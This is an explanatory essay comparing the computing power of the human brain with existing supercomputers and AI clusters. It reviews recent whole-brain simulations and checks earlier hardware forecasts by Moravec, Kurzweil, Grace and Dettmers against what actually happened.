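A team at Fudan University in Shanghai was the first to simulate 86 billion neurons with wiring based on brain measurements. Their model had 47.8 trillion synapses and ran on 14,012 GPUs (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that one second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 118.8 seconds when they fired about 30 times a second.

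The number of spikes more than quadrupled, but the computing time less than doubled. A straight line through those two results suggests that the computation would still take nearly 50 seconds if no neuron fired. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to the links between GPUs, which left the processors waiting for messages from one another.

Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, noted that the model had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the arithmetic of an exascale computer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. They assumed the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses; by the lower estimate of 10¹⁴, the model had about half. They inferred that the largest existing machines are roughly big enough to model every synapse. But running all the synapses in real time at the same efficiency would take a further 65 to 120 times as much computing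 power.

The researchers have medical uses in mind, and Wang and Aimone pointed out that many brain disorders develop over weeks or months, so a simulation should ideally run much faster than real time. At its best speed, the Fudan model would take more than five years to simulate a month of brain activity.

Feng and colleagues went further in September 2026, simulating 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the machine ranked first in the world that June, with 2.198 exaFLOP/s in double precision. The simulation used 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes and sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, which is 1.1% of those nodes' combined peak of about 2,220 petaFLOP/s.

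Communication was again a large part of the problem. The average message between processes was only 357 bytes, but network links reach full speed with packets of several kilobytes, so the researchers bundled messages heading in the same direction. Their model also included the time that signals take to travel along real nerve fibres, which averaged 76 simulation steps. They used this delay to send data before the receiving neurons needed it.

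To save memory, the program regenerates synapses from a rule when it needs them instead of storing them. Carlsmith mentions an earlier example, in which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich rebuilt the anatomy of his simulated brain at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 TB needed to store its synapses. Regenerating synapses makes sense on a machine with plenty of spare computing power, but a rule can only reproduce the wiring it generated in the first place. Synapse strengths that a brain has learned through experience would have to be stored.

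The abstract of *CerebroSim* reports how fast the program does arithmetic and how well it scales to more nodes, but not how fast it runs relative to real time. The 24 petaFLOP/s figure therefore can't be taken as a measurement of what a brain needs, although it happens to fall within Carlsmith's range.

A simulation of the mouse cortex shows how much computing power a more biologically detailed model requires. According to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025), it models the branches of each neuron and the electrical signals moving across their membranes. Feng and colleagues report that it had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and ran on 145,728 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer at an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s.

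| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Detail | Arithmetic per neuron (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | simplified, uniform neurons | – |
| CerebroSim, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | spiking neurons, regenerated synapses | 280,000 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | branching neurons with membrane currents | 810 million |

The mouse simulation used nearly 3,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron as CerebroSim, though the two may have run at different speeds. Scaling it up to a human brain would take about 28 exaFLOP/s if the computation grows in proportion to the number of synapses, or 70 if it grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The supercomputer LineShine reached 2.2 exaFLOP/s on a benchmark that suits such machines far better than brain models do.

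None of these models is a copy of a particular brain. The Fudan team inferred its model's wiring from a scan of one researcher's head, which Schons describes as having a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. In a visual task, the simulated activity correlated with real brain scans at just over 0.65. Schons found this unsurprising for such a large model and such a small test. A 2024 model of the fruit fly is much smaller, but it uses the fly's actual wiring diagram and correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming.

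### Which kinds of brain-scale machine exist?

If brain-scale means having as many transistors as the brain has synapses, existing large AI clusters qualify. Matching even the high estimate of the brain's synapses would take about 3,000 Rubin packages, and these clusters have tens of thousands of processors or more.

If matching a brain means running a model of one, the answer depends on the model. LineShine has already run one with 86 billion simple neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Running such a model in real time looks possible judging by memory and arithmetic alone. El Capitan's 5,400 TB of fast memory is more than the simple model needs, and Colossus can do about ten times the necessary arithmetic. But the network between processors may be too slow, since it held the Fudan model to a 65th of real speed at best. A human brain model with five compartments per neuron would need roughly as much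 memory as the largest clusters have, and the network problem would be worse. Models with hundreds of compartments per neuron, or with the chemistry of learning, are probably out of reach for now. Wang and Aimone thought that adding learning, dendrites and randomness could raise the computing requirements far beyond what conventional supercomputers can do.

A faithful model of a human brain is further away still, and faster computers alone wouldn't bring it much closer. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The cubic millimetre of cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped is still the largest such piece of human brain, and nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain, even a worm's. Schons guessed that the first human brain emulation might arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions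 of dollars, but said his date could be off by 20 to 50 years.

If brain-scale means enough hardware for human-level ability, most of the estimates suggest that it already exists. One rack of Rubin packages has more computing power than Carlsmith's main range, and five racks also have enough memory to hold a byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, however, imply that matching a single person takes one of the largest clusters in the world. Existing AI programs offer more direct evidence because they don't depend on any estimate of the brain. Schons observes that large language models have surpassed people at many cognitive tasks while working quite differently from brains, so today's hardware is enough for those tasks. We can't tell from the hardware estimates whether programs need a bigger machine or a better design for the tasks where they still fall short.

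## How have earlier forecasts of brain-equivalent hardware fared?

Several published dates for brain-equivalent hardware have passed. The forecasts were fairly accurate about how fast computers would do arithmetic, but less accurate about price and how fast machines can move data. The amount of hardware also turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could do.

### The price of a brain's worth of arithmetic

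Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on robot vision. He judged that the human retina makes about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. He estimated that the brain was 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He also allowed one byte of memory for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 TB. He predicted that such hardware would cost $1,000 in the 2020s, and that the largest supercomputers would be powerful enough by about 2008.

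He was right about speed. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, converted his figure for the brain to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008. The RTX 5080, a graphics card that NVIDIA launched at $999 in January 2025, does 5.6 × 10¹³ on 32-bit numbers. That price doesn't include the rest of the computer, but $1,000 in 1998 is worth about $2,000 today.

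He was wrong about memory. The card has 16 GB, about 1/6,000 of what he thought a brain needed. He had assumed that computers would continue to have roughly one byte of memory for each instruction per second, as they always had.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 was the first to pass it on the standard benchmark, in 2013.

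He also expected $1,000 to buy the same speed by about 2020 or 2023 (the essay gives both dates). The RTX 5080 does at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about a hundredth of the speed he forecast. Much of the error comes from his assumption that circuits specialised for neural networks would calculate at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors. The card's specialised circuits are only about four times as fast as its ordinary ones.

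Grace estimated that in 2015 brain-equivalent hardware cost $3 an hour by Moravec's figure and $1,000 an hour by a later Kurzweil figure of 10¹⁶. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of what it takes to emulate a brain, it cost between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour, depending on the level of detail. She guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years.

Hardware prices have fallen more slowly than Grace forecast. In 2025 an H100, which does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, rented for roughly $2 to $3 an hour, so 10¹⁶ operations a second cost $20 to $30 an hour. That is well below the $100 she expected around 2019, but seven to ten times what her rate of decline implies for 2025. The gap would be larger for 32-bit numbers, which graphics processors mostly used in 2015.

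Her next forecast is that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the lowest of the emulation estimates, should cost $100 an hour in 2027. That would take 250 Rubin packages at 16-bit precision, so each would have to rent for 40 cents an hour, which seems very unlikely. At 4-bit precision it would take only 20 packages, and renting each for $5 an hour would meet the forecast.

### Counting connections

Grace also tried traversed edges per second (TEPS), which leaves out arithmetic and measures how fast a computer can follow links through a very large random network. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies the brain's 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia, the best computer of the time, had managed 23 trillion, so it may already have matched a brain on this measure.

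Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, put the cost of brain-equivalent hardware at $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. She expected it to fall to $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

According to NVIDIA, a cluster of 8,192 H100s reached 410 trillion TEPS in November 2025. That is about twice the 204 trillion that had put Fugaku at the top of the Graph500 ranking, and well within the range estimated for the brain. But the test network had only 35 trillion links, at most a fifth as many as the brain has synapses.

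So far, the price has fallen more slowly than forecast. At $2 to $3 per processor per hour, the cluster would cost $16,000 to $25,000 an hour. If cost rises in proportion to speed, hardware matching even the low estimate for the brain would cost at least $700 an hour. The price of following a link fell only four- to sixfold in ten years, while the price of arithmetic fell 30- to 50-fold.

In August 2021 Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a dinner plate, announced what it called the "first brain-scale AI solution". It was describing existing equipment rather than making a forecast. The company compared the brain's 100 trillion synapses with a neural network's parameters, and said that one of its machines, with 2.4 petabytes of added memory, could support a network of 120 trillion parameters.

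A network with 120 trillion parameters would be impractical to train even on hardware that could store it. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and six operations per parameter for each token. For this network, that is 1.7 × 10³⁰ operations. At an assumed 10¹⁶ operations per second, one machine would need about five million years, and the largest cluster on offer, with 192 machines, would need nearly 30,000 years. Cerebras promised to save time by skipping multiplications by zero, but training would be practical only if the machines could skip nearly all the multiplications.

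### A brain ten million times as powerful

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that the usual estimates of the brain's computing power were far too low. He compared each neuron to a convolutional neural network, which applies small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. He gave each of the cerebellum's tiny granule cells a filter with 60 weights (three branches on each of four dendrites, over five time steps) and each of its large Purkinje cells 50,000 weights. His total for the brain was about 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten million times Moravec's number. He called it a lower bound because it leaves out learning, gene regulation and most of the chemistry inside the cell.

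Dettmers's estimate may still be right, since nobody has measured how much computing a brain does, but there are reasons to doubt it. It is about as high as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's upper figure, so the same objection about the brain's energy applies. Dettmers's inputs also conflict. He gave the brain 10 trillion synapses in total, but he gave the average neuron in the cerebellum 25,000, which implies more than 1,000 trillion.

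He then estimated when a supercomputer would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s on HPCG, a benchmark that involves moving a lot of data. Tianhe-2 scored 0.58 petaFLOP/s, about 21 doublings short. He got 2053 by assuming a doubling every 1.8 years, and 2078 by assuming one every three years. He also gave 2037 as the Moore's law date, but that requires a doubling every year, about twice as fast as Moore's law.

TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists LineShine first in June 2026 with 22.0 petaFLOP/s, and 新华网's *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首* (2026) reports the same score in November. That is 38 times Tianhe-2's score, or just over five doublings in 11 years. At this pace supercomputers would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s around 2059, so Dettmers's hardware forecast is holding up well by his own measure.

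But HPCG is a poor measure of how fast hardware runs AI. Dettmers expected deep learning to run even less efficiently than HPCG because its processors have to exchange so much data. LineShine's HPCG score is 1% of its score on the standard benchmark, whereas Meta reported using 38 to 43% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 H100s. At 40%, the 100,000 H100s in Colossus do about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 1/27 of Dettmers's figure for the brain, while LineShine's HPCG score is 1/49,000 of it.

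Supercomputer rankings also miss most new hardware. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that only 27 new machines joined the November 2026 list, the fewest ever, while buyers put their chips into AI clusters. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's installed AI computing equals that of more than 15 million H100s. Those H100s would have a combined peak of 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s, enough for about 14 brains even by Dettmers's figure.

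| Forecast | Quantity | Date given | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions a second and 100 TB for $1,000 | 2020s | Speed reached; memory about 6,000 times too small |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second in a supercomputer | 2010 | Reached in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | The same for $1,000 | 2020 to 2023 | About 100 times short |
| Grace, 2015 | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for $100 an hour | about 2019 | Reached by 2025 at the latest |
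| Grace, 2015 | 18 to 640 trillion TEPS for $100 an hour | 2022 to 2029 | Speed reached; price at least seven times too high |
| Cerebras, 2021 | Memory for 120 trillion parameters | already available | A claim about storage only |
| Dettmers, 2015 | 10²¹ FLOP/s on HPCG | 2053 or 2078 | On course for about 2059 |

### Convenient units

These forecasters had to choose a unit for comparing brains with machines, and the choice often mattered more than the hardware trend. Moravec scaled up from the retina by volume, which multiplied its billion instructions per second by 100,000. By his own numbers, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain has 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000. That would have given an estimate of 10¹² instructions per second, a hundred times lower than his.

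Moravec offered chess as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so the numbers agreed. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency, and a tenth or a thousandth would have seemed just as plausible.

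Kurzweil's figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection is at least 100 times the average firing rate that AI Impacts used. He argued that errors like this hardly matter because exponential growth makes up for them in a few years. His argument, like Son's version of it, holds only while the growth continues.

The forecast date also depends on what price counts as affordable. Moravec forecast when a $1,000 machine would match the brain. Grace thought someone would build an AI once the hardware cost $1 million, since a machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about that much. With the same estimate of the brain's computing power, the $1 million price gives a date more than a decade earlier.

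### When smaller transistors stopped getting faster

Moravec wrote that smaller components "operate more quickly with less energy", which was true of transistors at the time. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM had worked out the effects of shrinking every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k.

The energy needed to switch a transistor is proportional to C × V², where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the transistor holds per volt. Both shrink by a factor of k, so the energy falls by a factor of k³. The transistor also switches k times as fast, so its power falls by a factor of k². Because k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. In a typical generation, k was about 1.4, which gave twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, without using more power.

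This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, ended around 2005 because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off, and lowering its threshold (the gate voltage at which it turns on) by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage at least tenfold. At a fixed voltage, switching energy falls only by a factor of k while density still rises by k². A fully active chip then gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre with each generation, even at the same clock speed.

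Designers mostly stopped raising clock speeds. Intel sold a 3.8 GHz processor in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors now reach about 6 GHz. If speeds had kept rising 1.4-fold every two years, they would now be well over 100 GHz.

Moravec's speed forecast came true anyway because manufacturers found other ways to do more arithmetic. They put thousands of arithmetic units on a chip to work in parallel and shortened the numbers from 32 bits to 16 and then to 4. These methods work well for neural networks but don't speed up every task. A language model has to finish one token before it can start the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a practical limit of about 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. Extra processing power lets a chip serve more users at once, but it doesn't make one answer arrive much faster.

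The 2021 density projection and Hasler and Marr's roadmap both wrongly relied on circuits continuing to shrink quickly. Dettmers was more careful and expected physical limits to slow progress from around 2025, which fits the recent fall in density gains.

### From hardware to ability

In 2015 Grace described two extremes. The brain might use methods so simple that AI would match people soon after someone had enough hardware, or methods so clever that no realistic amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them. She thought the truth was probably in between, and noted that passing human-level hardware uneventfully would rule out the first extreme.

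Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. No robot revolution followed, so either the estimate was too low or hardware alone wasn't enough to cause one.

Kurzweil had said that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* quotes his 2001 estimate that the software would take until around 2030. He thought the most compelling route to that software was to scan a brain and copy its design. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists a simulation of the entire brain among his predictions for 2025, but nobody has made a faithful one. He was closer with another idea in the same essay, that computers would learn by reading the world's literature, as companies now train language models on huge collections of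 text.

Dettmers drew the strongest conclusion from hardware. He thought a technological singularity, in which AI quickly surpasses people and transforms the world, was unlikely this century. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that human-level AI would take at least 100 years. His forecast also assumed that such AI could not work with much less computing than a brain. He argued that evolution had heavily optimised the brain because it uses so much energy, and called the hope of doing better with less "rather arrogant".

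That premise has held up much worse than his hardware estimate. AI systems in 2026 prove major open theorems and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If Dettmers was right about the brain, they do this with far less computing than a person uses. A rack of 72 Rubin packages has a 16-bit peak of about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and his figure for the brain is nearly 4,000 times higher.

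Counting the computation used in training doesn't close the gap. At Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ operations a second, a brain performs about 10³⁰ operations in 30 years. Colossus, running its original 100,000 H100s at full speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ in a year, roughly 300 times fewer. A defender of the estimate could reply that proving theorems uses only a small part of what a brain does, but would then be conceding that a machine can match people at valuable work without matching the whole brain. Dettmers wrote that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation while the cerebrum carries out almost all of its important functions, so most of his 10²¹ may have little to do with reasoning.

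At Carlsmith's lower estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, a single H100 roughly matches a brain. Today's AI systems therefore have more computing power than a brain, and their success can't show that less would be enough. The evidence for that comes from older programs, at least for narrow tasks. Moravec described one called EQP, which in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a computer doing 50 million instructions a second, one two-millionth of his estimate for the brain.

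Whichever estimate is right, engineers built these machines by choosing hardware that multiplies large tables of numbers quickly and improving the programs and training methods until the results were good. They did not match transistors or processors to neurons, so brain parity is a poor test of whether a machine can acquire such abilities.

It is still an open question whether brain-equivalent hardware is enough to produce brain-level abilities. The same chip can run a program that proves theorems or one that does nothing useful, and a better program may add abilities without new hardware.
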